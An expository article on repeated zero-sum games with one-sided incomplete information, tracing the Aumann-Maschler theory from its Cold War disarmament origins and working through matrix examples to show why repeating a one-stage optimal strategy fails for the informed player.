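# Why repeating the one-stage optimal strategy fails in zero-sum games with private information

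## What is a repeated zero-sum game with private information?

In a repeated zero-sum game with private information, two players play the same game again and again, and whatever one wins, the other loses. Only one of them knows which game it is. The other starts with probabilities for the possible games and can learn more only by watching what the opponent does. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005), the Nobel committee's background paper, mentions a firm that does not know a competitor's costs and a country that does not know another's arsenal.

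When neither player has private information, each can play the best single-round strategy in every round, with fresh random draws each time, and do as well as the game allows. With private information, this approach fails for both players. The informed player reveals the private information by acting on it, and the uninformed player loses more than necessary by not learning from past play.

### Where the model came from

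The theory began as Cold War consulting work. In the early 1960s the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn founded a Princeton firm called Mathematica (unrelated to the later software), which started working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1964. In *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2005), Aumann, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, says that the first project dealt with inspection and that a larger one, from 1965, dealt with the Geneva disarmament talks. Because the talks took place repeatedly, a repeated game seemed a good model to Aumann and Michael Maschler. But the existing theory of repeated games assumed that all players knew everything about the game. In Geneva neither side knew how many weapons the other had, and an American proposal in one round could change what the Soviets believed and did in later rounds.

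The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had its own reasons to see negotiation as a series of rounds. According to its history of the Johnson years, by the end of 1963 general disarmament had receded and a long, slow process of negotiating single measures lay ahead. A small part of the agency's outside research involved game theory. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, credits the agency's Herbert Scoville with initiating the funding for the theorists, and judges their papers too technical to have influenced models in political science.

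Aumann, Maschler and, a little later, Richard Stearns wrote up the theory in reports dated 1966 to 1968, which hardly anyone could obtain for many years. The mathematician Sylvain Sorin first saw them in 1978, cited in another paper only by mysterious codes such as ACDA ST/80, and got copies only through a lucky acquaintance. MIT Press published the reports in 1995 in the book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, and Sorin tells this story in a review of the same title.

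The problem behind the reports was harder than the model that became standard. In gradual disarmament, according to the abstract of *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann, 1995), neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth even to itself, because that depended on the other side's arsenal and weapons technology. The two sides presumably also shared some interest in avoiding a war. In the standard model, only one side lacks information and their interests are completely opposed. This is very different from the Geneva talks, but it isolates the question of what a secret is worth when an opponent is watching. Aumann told Hart that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it", though he warned that any summary misleads.

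### Matrix games and what it means to secure an amount

A repeated zero-sum game is built from matrix games. In a matrix game, player 1 picks a row of a table and player 2 simultaneously picks a column. The number where the row and column meet is the amount player 2 pays player 1; if it is negative, player 1 pays player 2. Player 1 tries to maximise this number and player 2 tries to minimise it.

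For example, in a coin-matching game from MIT OpenCourseWare, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins $2 if both coins show heads, wins $4 if both show tails, and loses $3 if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | −3 |
| Tails | −3 | 4 |

If player 1 always shows the same side, an opponent who has guessed which one will mismatch it, and player 1 loses 3. Player 1 can do much better by randomising with a mixed action, which assigns a probability to each available action. If player 1 shows heads with probability x, the expected payoff is 2x − 3(1 − x) = 5x − 3 against heads and −3x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 7x against tails. The first expression rises with x and the second falls, so player 1's worst-case expected payoff is highest where they are equal. This happens at x = 7/12, where both equal −1/12.

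With this mixed action player 1 loses about 8 cents a round on average, whatever player 2 does. To secure an amount means exactly this: to have a strategy whose expected payoff is at least that amount against every strategy of the opponent. For player 2 the inequality points the other way, and since the table is symmetric, player 2 can also show heads with probability 7/12 and hold player 1 to −1/12. Both players can secure the same number, and that number is the value of the game. (The sums 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 make the game look fair. It slightly favours player 2.)

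John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that this is no accident of the example. Every matrix game with finitely many rows and columns has a value. If M is the matrix, and x and y are the mixed actions of players 1 and 2, then

max over x of min over y of Σ x(i) M(i, j) y(j) = min over y of max over x of Σ x(i) M(i, j) y(j),

where the sum runs over all rows i and columns j. On the left, player 1 commits to a mixed action first and player 2 replies with full knowledge of it; on the right the order is the opposite. The theorem therefore implies that a player loses nothing if the opponent learns the probabilities, as long as the opponent does not learn the result of the draw.

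Securing an amount means securing it against an opponent who knows the player's rule. If player 1's rule depends on the secret, that opponent can learn something about the secret from player 1's actions.

### The Aumann-Maschler model

Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, which shares its title with the book, sets out the standard model. The model has a finite number of states, each with its own payoff matrix, and all the matrices have the same rows and columns.

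1. Chance draws the state once, before play, according to a prior p, a set of probabilities that both players know. With two states a and b, p is the probability of a.
2. Player 1 learns the state. Player 2 does not, but knows all the matrices and knows that player 1 has this information.
3. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column, simultaneously.
4. Both see the row and the column. The matrix for the true state determines the payoff, but nobody announces it.
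5. The players go back to step 3, with the same matrix, for the next stage.

The opening chance move follows the approach of John Harsanyi, who also worked on the Mathematica project, as Sorin notes in *Aumann and Game Theory* (2023). It replaces a game that player 2 does not know with a larger game that both players know, in which expected payoffs are well defined. This requires the players to agree on the prior.

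Step 4 keeps payoffs hidden from player 2 because, in many games, a single payoff would reveal the state. Player 1 can still calculate every payoff from the state and the two actions. Renault gives the example of bargaining over units of an asset whose final value is revealed only at the end. Because payoffs stay hidden, player 2's only evidence about the state is the rows that player 1 has chosen.

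### Strategies, and why i.i.d. play is such a special case

A strategy for player 2 assigns a mixed action to every possible list of past actions. Player 1's strategy can also depend on the state. If each player has two actions, there is one list before stage 1 (the empty one), four before stage 2 and sixteen before stage 3. A three-stage strategy therefore consists of 21 probabilities for player 2 and, with two states, 42 for player 1. A ten-stage strategy for player 2 consists of 349,525 probabilities.

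I.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) play uses the same mixed action at every stage, drawn independently each time. However long the game lasts, player 2's strategy is described by one probability and player 1's by two, one for each state. This excludes nearly everything a strategy could do. For example, player 2 ignores player 1's past actions, which are the only evidence about the state, and player 1 cannot use the secret for a while and then stop.

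I.i.d. play also cannot link one stage with another. Suppose player 1 tosses a coin once, before the first stage, and then plays Top forever after heads and Bottom forever after tails. Each row has probability 1/2 at any single stage, as it would with a new toss every time, but after stage 1 the opponent knows every later row. This strategy still fits the definition above, because it amounts to playing each row with probability 1/2 at stage 1 and then repeating whatever came up. More generally, by Kuhn's theorem, randomising stage by stage can produce the same probabilities over courses of play as drawing a whole plan at the start, provided that the stage-by-stage rule may depend on the past, which i.i.d. play does not allow.

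A one-stage optimal strategy is optimal in the game where the state is drawn and the players then play once. For player 1, it specifies a mixed action for each state. The question is why playing this strategy afresh at every stage fails.

### Payoffs over many stages

In the game with n stages, player 1's payoff is the expected value of (g_1 + … + g_n)/n, where g_t is the payoff at stage t and the expectation is over the draw of the state and the players' randomising. For a fixed n, each player has finitely many deterministic plans, so the n-stage game is a matrix game with plans as rows and columns. By the minimax theorem, it has a value, v_n(p). The value of the game played once is v_1(p).

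The discounted payoff instead gives early stages more weight. For a discount rate λ above 0 and at most 1, it is the expected value of

λ · [g_1 + (1 − λ) g_2 + (1 − λ)² g_3 + …].

The factor λ in front makes the weights add up to one, so the result is comparable with an average. At λ = 0.01 the first hundred stages carry about 63 per cent of the weight. A smaller λ means more patient players. The discounted game has a value for every λ.

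When a game has no known end, we would like to use the long-run average payoff, which is the limit of the n-stage average as n grows. A strategy that earns 1 at each of the first 100 stages and nothing afterwards averages 1 over 100 stages, 0.01 over 10,000 stages, and 0 in the long run. But the limit need not exist. If the payoffs alternate between blocks of ones and blocks of zeros, with each block twice as long as the one before, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

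The uniform value avoids this problem. In Renault's definition, player 1 can secure an amount w in the long game if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy and a number N such that the expected average payoff is at least w − ε in every game of N or more stages, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can secure w if a strategy similarly keeps the payoff to at most w + ε, whatever player 1 does. If both can secure w, it is the uniform value. A game has at most one uniform value. If it had two, player 1 could secure the larger and player 2 the smaller, so for small enough ε, playing those strategies against each other in a long enough game would require a payoff that is both above and below the midpoint of the two values.

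In that definition, the player picks the strategy before knowing the length of the game, and it has to be nearly optimal for every length from N onwards. This is a stronger requirement than the one for v_n(p), where the player may tailor the strategy to n and, for instance, save a surprise for the last stage. When a uniform value exists, v_n(p) approaches it as n grows, and so do the discounted values as λ goes to zero. Aumann and Maschler proved that a uniform value always exists in their standard model.

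### Three small games

Most of the argument uses three examples from Renault. Each example has two states, each with prior probability 1/2. Only player 1 knows which half of the table applies.

Game A:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Sometimes player 1 can act on the secret at every stage and be no worse off when player 2 works it out, as Game A will show.

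Game B:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Game B differs from Game A only in that the two states are swapped and each −1 becomes a 1. But it will serve as an example of stage-by-stage play failing for both players.

Game C has a third column:

| | State a: Left | State a: Middle | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Middle | State b: Right |
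|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Game C will show that player 1 may do best by revealing part of the secret. The first of the reports, republished as Aumann (2025), *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, already had sections on partial disclosure, full disclosure, and information that brings no long-run benefit. In Game C, player 1's choice of row changes the payoff only when player 2 plays Right. Against Left and Middle, the row can affect only what player 2 believes about the state.

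## Why is it enough to repeat a one-stage strategy when nobody has private information?

Suppose the players of the coin-matching game play a thousand rounds, and player 1 shows heads with probability 7/12 independently in each round. By round 500, player 2 has seen 499 rounds but cannot use them to do better, because player 1's expected payoff is −1/12 whether player 2 shows heads or tails.

### The proof

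The general argument is hardly longer. Let M be a matrix that both players know, v its value, and x* an optimal mixed action for player 1. Optimality in the one-stage game means that, for every mixed action y of player 2,

Σ x*(i) M(i, j) y(j) ≥ v.

Player 1 now uses x* at every stage, with fresh draws.

1. Fix any strategy of player 2 and any list h of actions before stage t. After h, player 2's strategy prescribes some mixed action y_h.
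2. Player 1's new draw is independent of player 2's choice. Given h, the expected payoff at stage t is therefore Σ x*(i) M(i, j) y_h(j), which is at least v.
3. Player 2 can influence which histories are likely. But the expected payoff is at least v after each of them, so the overall expectation of g_t is at least v too.
4. Each stage therefore contributes at least v on average, and so does any weighted average of stages. This covers the n-stage game, where each stage has weight 1/n, and the discounted game, where stage t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1).

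If player 2 repeats an optimal mixed action y* in the same way, the inequalities reverse, and the expected payoff is at most v at every stage. Both players can therefore guarantee v, so v_n = v for every n, and every discounted value is also v. The uniform value is v too, and the ε and N in its definition are unnecessary here, because repeating the optimal action guarantees exactly v from the first stage on, even if the player doesn't know how long the game will last.

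Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, a handbook chapter, disposes of all this in a parenthesis, calling the zero-sum case "trivial". (In games that are not zero-sum, repetition matters a great deal, because threats of later punishment can sustain cooperation.)

Step 2 relies on two facts. First, the players face the same game M at every stage, whatever they did in h. Otherwise, a good action now might lead to a worse game later. Second, neither player learns anything about present payoffs from past play, so M describes the stakes after h as well as it did at the start. If the players could learn about the payoffs, x* might be a poor choice given what they had found out.

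The proof shows that repeating x* is enough, but a player with several optimal mixed actions can do equally well by switching between them. Still, there is little room for a more elaborate strategy against a competent opponent. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves that if neither player can gain by deviating from a pair of strategies in the n-stage game, then after every history the pair can produce, both players' mixed actions are optimal in the one-stage game. Otherwise one of them could gain at that stage, play a one-stage optimal strategy from then on, and lose nothing later.

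A strategy that secures the value is safe against every opponent, but it can do much worse than the best possible strategy against a weak one. If player 2 shows heads in every round of the coin-matching game, player 1 could win $2 a round by always showing heads, but the 7/12 strategy still loses an average of 8 cents a round.

### The average that the players actually see

So far the result concerns expected payoffs, but the players see only one run of the game. The stages of that run need not be independent, because player 2 may react to earlier stages, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply directly.

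Sorin applies an extension of the strong law of large numbers to the difference, at each stage, between the actual payoff and its expectation given the past. These differences are bounded, have mean zero and are uncorrelated across stages, so their average converges to zero with probability one. Since each expectation given the past is at least v, the average payoff cannot stay below v by any fixed amount in the long run.

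In the coin-matching game, player 1's 8-cent disadvantage becomes clear only over many rounds. With the 7/12 strategy, the standard deviation of a single payoff is about $2.46 when player 2 shows heads and $3.45 when player 2 shows tails. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the average payoff can therefore be as high as 35 cents, which is large enough to hide the disadvantage. After 10,000 rounds it is at most 3.5 cents, which is small enough for the disadvantage to show.

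### Why the draws must be fresh and hidden

Step 2 also depends on player 2 being unable to predict the draw. If player 2 could see player 1's coin before choosing, player 1 would lose $3 every round. Reusing a single draw forever has nearly the same effect, because player 2 knows player 1's move from the second round on.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, measured how much a player can lose when short of fresh random draws. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two pennies match and loses 1 if they differ, so the value is 0 and optimal play uses one random bit (a fair coin toss) per stage. They proved that a player with fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n stages can be made to lose at least γ per stage on average. With half the necessary bits, for example, the loss can be half a unit per stage.

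Knowing the player's rule, the opponent lists every plan that the random bits could produce, rules out those inconsistent with past play, and bets on the move that most of the remaining plans make next. If a fraction p of those plans make that move, the opponent expects to win 2p − 1 at that stage and to learn −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about the plan. These two amounts add up to at least 1. If the plans are evenly split, the opponent wins nothing on average but learns a full bit, and if they all agree, the opponent learns nothing but wins for certain. Over n stages, the expected winnings plus the expected number of bits learned are therefore at least n. There are at most n(1 − γ) bits to learn, so the expected winnings are at least nγ.

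With a single coin toss for the whole game, the formula gives a loss of 1 − 1/n per stage, which is correct because the first stage is fair and the player is certain to lose the other n − 1. Hubáček and colleagues extended the result to all two-player zero-sum games in which optimal play requires randomness. The number of random bits has to grow in proportion to the number of stages.

The opponent's bookkeeping takes an enormous amount of computation, which matters if both players have limited computing power. Budinich and Fortnow show that in this case a player can replace most of the fresh random draws with the output of a pseudorandom generator run on a short random seed, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). The standard theory doesn't limit the players' computing power.

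### When both players are equally ignorant

The argument also covers some games in which the players do not know the matrix. One example is a version of the Aumann-Maschler model in which player 1, like player 2, knows only the prior and not the state, and both players see actions but not payoffs.

Neither player's choices can now depend on the state, so any given course of play is equally likely in every state. By Bayes' rule, watching it changes nobody's probabilities. After any history, the expected payoff from row i and column j is the prior-weighted average of the payoffs in the different states, which with two states is

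p M_a(i, j) + (1 − p) M_b(i, j).

This is the average game. As Renault puts it for a player 1 who deliberately ignores the state, it is as if the players were repeating the average matrix. The proof above then applies with the average matrix in place of M, and the repeated game is worth u(p) at every length. For the three small games at prior 1/2, the calculation is short:

| | Average game, Top row | Average game, Bottom row | u(1/2) |
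|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | −1/2, 0 | 0, −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Game B | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Game C | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 |

In Games A and B, each player plays each action with probability 1/2. In Game C, player 2 plays Right, so player 1's action does not affect the expected payoff.

The realised payoff can still differ greatly from the expected payoff. If player 1 always plays Top in Game C and player 2 always plays Right, both are playing optimally, and the expected payoff is 0. But the actual payoff is 2 at every stage in state a and −2 at every stage in state b. The law of large numbers evens out the players' repeated draws but not the state, because chance draws the state only once.

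### Equal information is not enough

Even when neither player has private information, stage-by-stage play can fail if both learn something during the game. In the simplest example, player 2 has no choice. Player 1 chooses between Safe and Try, both players see the payoff, and each state has probability 1/2.

| | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Try | 2 | −2 |

If the game lasts one stage, Try has an expected payoff of (2 − 2)/2 = 0 and Safe yields 1, so Safe is optimal. Repeating Safe yields 1 at every stage. Randomly mixing in Try does not help, because if player 1 plays Try with a fixed probability q at every stage, regardless of the results, the expected payoff per stage is 1 − q.

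Suppose player 1 plays Try once and observes the payoff. If it is 2, the state is a, and player 1 keeps playing Try and gets 2 per stage. If it is −2, the state is b, and player 1 switches to Safe and gets 1 per stage. The expected payoff is 0 in the first stage and (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2 in each later stage, so the expected long-run average is 3/2.

Over n stages, experimenting earns an expected total of 3(n − 1)/2, while always playing Safe earns n. Experimenting is worse at n = 2, equal at n = 3 and better from n = 4. In the discounted game, it is better when λ is below 1/3. If player 1 experiments at all, it should be in the first stage, because player 1 earns 1 instead of an expected 3/2 for each stage of delay.

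The matrix never changes here, so the first fact behind the proof still holds. The second fails because both players learn everything about the present payoffs from a single past payoff. If the payoffs were hidden, as in the standard model, nobody would learn anything from Try, and playing Safe forever would again be optimal.

### When the game itself changes

The first fact can also fail while the second holds, as in a stochastic game, where everyone always knows the current state but the state changes from stage to stage with probabilities that depend on the players' actions. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper of the same name introduced the first general dynamic model of a game.

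Actions now have two effects: they earn a payoff, and they help to determine the next game. Shapley's equation for the discounted value combines the two. If g(k, i, j) is the payoff in state k and q(k′ | k, i, j) is the probability of moving to state k′, then

v_λ(k) = val [ λ g(k, i, j) + (1 − λ) Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) v_λ(k′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states k′ and val means the value of the matrix game with rows i and columns j. A one-stage optimal strategy takes account of the first term and ignores the second.

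The Big Match, which Renault (2019) analyses in detail in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, shows how badly this can go wrong. An asterisk means that the payoff repeats for ever, whatever the players do afterwards.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1* | 0* |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

When played once, this is a matching game with value 1/2, and player 1 should play each row with probability 1/2. Suppose player 1 repeats this strategy at every stage and player 2 always plays Right. Player 1 earns 1 per stage until Top first comes up, and 0 from then on. The expected total over n stages is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ, which is less than 1 for every n, so the average per stage goes to zero as n grows, even though the value of the n-stage game is always 1/2.

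In the Big Match, the right probability of Top for player 1 depends on how many stages remain. Solving the n-stage version of Shapley's equation gives a probability of 1/(N + 1) when N stages remain, which is 1/2 at the last stage and 1/101 with a hundred stages to go. Player 2, however, can hold player 1 to an average payoff of 1/2 by playing each column with probability 1/2 at every stage.

If player 1 does not know how long the game will last, no strategy that ignores player 2's past actions secures more than zero, even if its probabilities change over time. In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that secures more by using those actions. Player 1 counts how many more times player 2 has played Right than Left. If the difference is m, player 1 plays Top with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where M is a large fixed number. After many Rights, player 1 has been earning well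 and rarely risks playing Top. As player 2 plays Left more often, Top becomes more attractive and player 1 plays it with higher probability. With a large enough M, player 1 can secure an amount as close to 1/2 as desired.

Player 1 therefore needs some memory of the past. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) proved in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that player 1 still can't guarantee anything in the long run with a fixed, finite number of memory states that player 2 can observe. They also found that if the number can grow, on the order of log n memory states over n stages are enough for nearly optimal play in the Big Match and every other stochastic game with finitely many states and actions.

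### Shared learning as a changing game

Games like Safe and Try can be treated as stochastic games in which the players' shared belief about the true state acts as the state. The true state stays fixed, but the belief changes, both players know it, and their actions affect how it changes. Kohlberg and Zamir (1974), in *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, proved that when both players always have the same information about a fixed state, v_n converges and the infinitely repeated game has a value equal to the limit.

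Sorin's *Symmetric Incomplete Information Games as Stochastic Games* explains the method for deterministic signals. If a pair of actions reveals nothing, the players receive the average payoff and keep the same belief. If it reveals something, it rules out at least one state, and the game that remains can be replaced by its value. The game can therefore be solved first for beliefs with fewer possible states.

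One of his examples has three equally likely states. The players do not see payoffs, but some actions produce a public signal.

| | State 1: Left | State 1: Right | State 2: Left | State 2: Right | State 3: Left | State 3: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Top with Left reveals whether the state is 3, and Top with Right reveals whether it is 1. Bottom reveals nothing. Each matrix has value 0 once it is known.

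After Top and Left, the state is 3 with probability 1/3, and the rest of the game is then worth 0. With probability 2/3, only states 1 and 2 remain, equally likely. Player 1 can then secure an average of 1 by always playing Bottom, and player 2 can keep the average from exceeding 1 by always playing Left. So the rest of the game is worth 2/3 on average after Top and Left and, by a similar calculation, −2/3 after Top and Right. Bottom doesn't change the belief about the state, and its average payoff is −2/3 against Left and 2/3 against Right.

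| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3* | −2/3* |
| Bottom | −2/3 | 2/3 |

This is the Big Match with payoffs of 2/3 and −2/3 in place of 1 and 0, so its long-run value is 0.

Repeating the one-stage optimum does much worse. The average game at the prior is worth −2/9, and player 1's optimal action in it is to play Top with probability 2/3. If player 1 repeats this and ignores the signals, player 2, who sees the same signals, soon learns the state and plays the better column against it. Player 1 then gets 0 in state 1 and −4/3 in each of the other two states. The long-run average is −8/9, far below the one-stage value.

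## What does the informed player secure by repeating a strategy independently at each stage?

When only player 1 knows the state, player 2 can learn about it only from the rows player 1 chooses. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, call this a fundamental difference between playing once and playing repeatedly. In one of their examples, an attacker jamming a wireless sensor network may see which channel the network uses but cannot measure how much data gets through.

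Game B fits a simple version of this story. Suppose a network has two channels, and only channel 1 works in state a and only channel 2 in state b. The operator knows the state. At each stage, the operator sends on channel 1 (Top) or channel 2 (Bottom), and the attacker blocks channel 2 (Left) or channel 1 (Right). The operator earns 1 if it sends on the working channel and the attacker blocks the other one, and 0 otherwise.

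### Using the secret at every stage

If they play only once, the operator should use the working channel. To check this, let x_a and x_b be the probabilities that player 1 plays Top in states a and b. With a prior of 1/2, the expected payoff is x_a/2 against Left and (1 − x_b)/2 against Right. Neither can exceed 1/2, and both equal 1/2 only if x_a = 1 and x_b = 0. So v_1(1/2) = 1/2, and player 1's only optimal one-stage strategy is to play Top in state a and Bottom in state b.

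A second argument for this strategy seems to apply at every stage. In state a, the payoff from Top is never lower than the payoff from Bottom, whichever column player 2 chooses, and the reverse holds in state b.

If player 1 repeats this strategy at every stage, the expected payoff in the first stage is still 1/2. But player 2, who knows player 1's rule, can infer the state from the first row played, and from then on plays Right after Top and Left after Bottom. Every later payoff is 0. The average over n stages is therefore 1/(2n), which is 1/20 for ten stages and 1/200 for a hundred. With discounting, it is λ/2. Player 1 therefore secures 0 in the long run, although the long-run value of Game B is 1/4.

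The matrix still never changes in Game B, so what breaks the earlier stage-by-stage proof is its other premise, that nobody learns about present payoffs from past play. We can see exactly where. If x_a and x_b now stand for whole mixed actions, one-stage optimality means that, for every mixed action y of player 2,

p Σ x_a(i) M_a(i, j) y(j) + (1 − p) Σ x_b(i) M_b(i, j) y(j) ≥ v_1(p).

The same y appears in both terms because player 2, having seen nothing, must act the same way in both states. After a history h, player 2 can act differently in the two states, because different states lead to different histories. The correct weights given h are also the posterior probabilities instead of p and 1 − p. If the posterior probability of state a is q, fully using the secret secures only the smaller of q and 1 − q at the next stage, which is 1/2 at the prior and 0 once player 2 is certain of the state.

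Drawing a fresh row at each stage does not help player 1 here. Player 1's rows are independent given the state, but player 2 does not know the state, so the earlier rows are evidence about the later ones. In the coin-matching game, watching 499 rounds did not help player 2, while in Game B watching one round is enough.

The dominance argument fails for a related reason. It compares Top and Bottom with player 2's column held fixed, which is correct within a stage, but player 1's row also affects the columns player 2 will choose later. Laraki and Sorin, in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*, describe a trade-off in which using the information gives player 1 more strategies in the present stage, but revealing it reduces the advantage player 1 can hope for in the future.

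### Ignoring the secret

Player 1 can instead ignore the state. The rows then reveal nothing about the state, so the earlier proof applies to the average game. By repeating an optimal action of that game, player 1 secures u(p) at every stage, whatever the length of the repeated game. In Game B with prior 1/2, u(p) is 1/4.

In Game B, the average game at prior p pays p for Top and Left, 1 − p for Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. Its value is p(1 − p), and player 1's optimal probability of Top is 1 − p. If state a has probability 0.8, player 1 should therefore play Top only a fifth of the time, even when player 1 knows that the state is a and that Bottom earns nothing. If player 1 played Top more often, player 2 would do best to play Right, which gives player 1 nothing in state a, the likelier state.

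Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) point out in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that the informed player can guarantee the value of the game in which neither player knows the state by never using the information. This holds for any bounded payoff that depends on the whole course of play, not just for average payoffs.

So an i.i.d. strategy can secure the long-run value of Game B. That strategy is not optimal in the one-stage game, where it secures only 1/4 although player 1 could secure 1/2.

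Suppose player 1 uses the secret only slightly, playing Top with probability 0.51 in state a and 0.49 in state b. At the first stage this secures 0.255, compared with 0.25 from ignoring the secret. After seeing one row, player 2 considers one state slightly more likely and plays the column that guards against it, which reduces the expected payoff to 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499. Further rows make player 2's guess more reliable. Against player 2's best replies, player 1's total stays above what ignoring the secret would have earned for the first four stages, then falls below it from the fifth.

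In the long run, this small lean reduces player 1's guarantee to 0. Player 2 needs about 8,800 stages to reduce the chance of misjudging the state to 3 per cent, but once player 2 knows the state, the right column holds player 1 to 0. The long-run guarantee of i.i.d. play is therefore discontinuous, at 1/4 if the two probabilities are both exactly 1/2 and 0 if they differ at all. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, likewise explain that any advantage from a slight use of the secret is short-lived and far too small to make up for the later losses.

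People find it hard to ignore what they know. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had 33 pairs of subjects in Strasbourg play Game B for between one and five stages, with all payoffs multiplied by ten. In the five-stage games, informed subjects chose the row that matched the state 58, 71, 74, 85 and 98 per cent of the time in stages one to five. The share should have been very close to one half in the first four stages. Using the secret at the last stage is harmless because player 2 has no later stage in which to exploit it.

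Still, the subjects were far from blindly repeating the one-stage optimum. On the scale of Game B, informed subjects earned an average of 0.265 per stage in these five-stage games, whereas full use of their information secures only 0.1. Subjects in a separate treatment where neither player knew the state earned 0.21, so the information was worth having even for people who overused it. Their opponents could also make mistakes, so these payoffs do not show what the subjects' strategies would have secured.

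### The best that i.i.d. play can do

Fully using the information and fully ignoring it are two of many i.i.d. strategies. For any number of states, an i.i.d. strategy assigns a mixed action x_k to each state k, and player 1 draws independently from x_k at every stage. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, calls a stage a period of revelation if the uninformed player is still uncertain about the state and the informed player's mixed action depends on it. If an i.i.d. strategy uses different mixed actions in two states, every stage is a period of revelation while the uninformed player remains uncertain.

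This determines what player 2 can learn in the end. If x_k and x_l differ, the long-run frequencies of the rows differ too, and player 2 will eventually be able to tell the states k and l apart. If they are the same, player 2 will never be able to. So the strategy sorts the states into groups, with one mixed action for each group. Let P(G) be the prior probability that the state lies in group G, and let p_G be the posterior of someone who has learned that it does and nothing more. Then the most that player 1 can secure in the long run with i.i.d. play is

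max over all groupings of Σ P(G) u(p_G),

where the sum runs over the groups.

To see that player 1 can secure this much:

1. Choose a grouping. In every state of group G, play an optimal mixed action of the average game at p_G.
2. Suppose that somebody even told player 2 the group before the first stage. Player 1's rows would then reveal nothing further, and the two would be repeating the average game at p_G. By the stage-by-stage proof, player 1 gets at least u(p_G) at every stage.
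3. A player 2 without this help cannot do better, because player 2 could always have disregarded it. Averaging over the groups gives Σ P(G) u(p_G), for every length of the game.

(Two groups may happen to have the same optimal mixed action. Player 2 then cannot distinguish them, which never hurts player 1.)

To see that player 1 cannot secure more:

4. Take any i.i.d. strategy and group the states by their mixed actions. At each stage, player 2 guesses the group from the frequencies of the rows so far, and plays the column that is best against that group's mixed action at p_G.
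5. If the guess is right, the expected payoff is at most u(p_G), since no mixed action secures more than that in the average game at p_G.
6. The probability of a wrong guess shrinks exponentially with the number of stages. A wrong guess costs player 2 at most a fixed amount, so the total expected cost of all wrong guesses is finite, however long the game. Its contribution to the average goes to zero.

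With two states there are only two groupings. Player 1 can treat the states alike and secure u(p), or treat them differently, in which case player 2 learns the state and player 1 gets the average of the two matrices' values. In Game B these amounts are p(1 − p) and 0, so ignoring the state is the best i.i.d. strategy at every prior strictly between 0 and 1.

Three states can be grouped in five ways, and the informed player may do best by revealing one distinction and hiding another. For example, we can add a third state, c, and a third row, Out, to Game B. Out yields 1 in state c and 0 in states a and b, whichever column player 2 chooses, and the two original rows yield 0 in state c. If all three states are equally likely, the formula gives the following guarantees.

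| What player 2 learns in the end | Best long-run guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 |
| Whether the state is a | 1/3 |
| Whether the state is b | 1/3 |
| Whether the state is c | 1/2 |
| The exact state | 1/3 |

Player 1 should play Out in state c, which reveals that state at once but loses nothing. In states a and b, Player 1 should play Top and Bottom with probability 1/2 each. The one-stage optimal strategy, which plays the matching row in each state, secures 2/3 at the first stage but only 1/3 at each later stage.

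### Game C, where no i.i.d. strategy is good enough

If x_a and x_b are again the probabilities of Top in states a and b, player 1's expected payoff at the first stage of Game C is 2 against Left, 2 against Middle and 2(x_a − x_b) against Right. The best choice for a single stage is again Top in state a and Bottom in state b, which secures an expected payoff of 2. Every column limits player 1 to at most 2 in expectation, so v_1(1/2) = 2.

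If player 1 repeats this strategy, player 2 knows the state after one stage and plays Middle in state a or Left in state b. Each of these columns gives a payoff of 0 in its state, whatever player 1 does, so player 1's average payoff over n stages is 2/n. Ignoring the private information also fails, because u(1/2) is 0 in Game C.

Between them, these two cases cover both groupings, so the formula settles what every other i.i.d. strategy can secure in Game C. It gives these results at prior 1/2:

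| | Player 2 never learns the state | Player 2 learns the state | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Game B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Game C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

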